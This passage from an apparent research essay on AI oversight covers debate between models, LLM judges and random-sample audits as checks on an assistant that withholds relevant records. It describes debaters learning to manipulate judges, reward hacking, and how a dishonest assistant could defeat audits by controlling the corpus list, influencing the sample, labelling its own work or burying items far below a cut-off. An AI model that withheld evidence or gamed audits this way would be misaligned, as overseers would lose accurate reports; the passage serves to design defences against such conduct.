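Other results are mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies often found no benefit when the judge could already see all the information, which is consistent with debate being most useful against omissions. Its own tests used code and logic problems with checkable answers. Debate beat consultancy in the three most capable of five model pairings. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge verified the critic's points instead of just summarising them. In the other two pairings, debate had no effect, and judges verified far less once a critic had spoken. Further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit, so one independent critique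 may provide most of the gain with less computation.

A judge may also see the missing evidence and ignore it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined LLM judges that had ruled for one side of a claim when their instructions allowed them to call the evidence mixed. When the judges had to list the evidence for and against before ruling, most of them usually listed the counterevidence and then ruled against it. Two judges with downloadable weights did so less often, in 47% and 35% of these cases. If an opponent exposes an omission to a judge that behaves this way, the judge lists the new evidence but doesn't change its verdict.

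Training debaters raises a further difficulty, because they learn whatever wins. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate reduced models' tendency to exploit flaws in an AI judge's scoring. But it also concludes that current models learn to manipulate the judge by default unless the designers restrict the debaters, and that pointing out mistakes, or exploiting the judge's blind spots, is much easier to learn than convincing a judge of the truth. It adds that the outcome may differ for tasks whose results people find hard to evaluate.

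A dishonest debater can hide a flaw in an argument too complicated to check, and theoretical work has made some progress on this problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises a 2025 proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that, under certain stability assumptions, a modified form of debate lets an honest debater win without much more computing power than its opponent. But debate cannot reveal a document that neither side has found, whatever rules it follows.

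An opponent therefore has to search the same material without making the same omissions. If it finds 80% of the records that the assistant withholds, and the judge verifies and acts on 70% of those, the debate corrects 56% of the omissions. An opponent that is a copy of the assistant may skip an archive that the assistant skipped and find far fewer. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it was thorough.

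### Sampling the work of a dishonest assistant

A random sample works without an opponent or any knowledge of the assistant's motives. In the example of 100,000 sentences, 300 clean labels showed that the selection rule had missed at most 853 relevant ones. That calculation did not depend on why the rule had missed them, because in Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's model of a finite corpus, the sentences, their true labels and the selection are all fixed, and only the auditors' draw is random. An assistant that deliberately excluded 854 relevant sentences would have the same chance of a clean sample, just under 2.5%, as one that overlooked 854 by accident. It could not improve that chance by choosing which 854 to exclude, because every excluded sentence is equally likely to be in the sample.

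This holds only if the overseer, the person responsible for the audit, controls three things.

The corpus list has to come from a source other than the assistant. If the assistant exports the list and leaves out 500 of the company's 10,000 transcripts, even a perfectly conducted audit will cover only the other 9,500. The overseer should take the list from the system that stores the transcripts, before the assistant makes its selection, and compare the total with an independent count such as billing records. A list can be incomplete even when nobody withholds anything, as Anthropic's was when its first review missed the fourth incident.

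The overseer must also draw the random sample, and only after the assistant has handed over its final selection. If the assistant could know or influence which items the auditors will read, its selection and the sample would no longer be independent, and the 2.5% figure would not be valid.

Finally, the labels must come from someone who reads the original records. A labeller who sees only the assistant's summary of each transcript can't detect what the summary leaves out. If the assistant or a copy of it does the labelling, the auditors can't assume any minimum sensitivity, because it may fail to report the items the assistant withheld. The records must also come from an independent source, because auditors who sample logs that an agent wrote about itself can't find what it never wrote down.

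Methods that rely on the assistant's scores lose their protection when the assistant may be dishonest. An estimate of recall built from its predicted probabilities can be wrong by any amount. Sampling mostly from just below the cut-off gives a valid certificate if the auditors calculate it properly, but the assistant can score a withheld item far below the cut-off, where few items are sampled. The quantile rule still works as long as the assistant never learns which items are in the advance sample. If the assistant ranks relevant items near the bottom, the reviewers will reach the sampled ones late and read much more than they expected, but they will not stop too early more often than the rule allows.

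The label counts in the first table apply to dishonest assistants as well. A clean sample of 30,000 from 10 million transcripts is strong evidence that the assistant isn't withholding 1,000 relevant ones. But if the assistant withholds a single decisive transcript, the same sample has a 99.7% chance of missing it. To find that transcript, an overseer has to rely on someone with a reason to look for it, such as an opponent or an engineer who remembers the incident.
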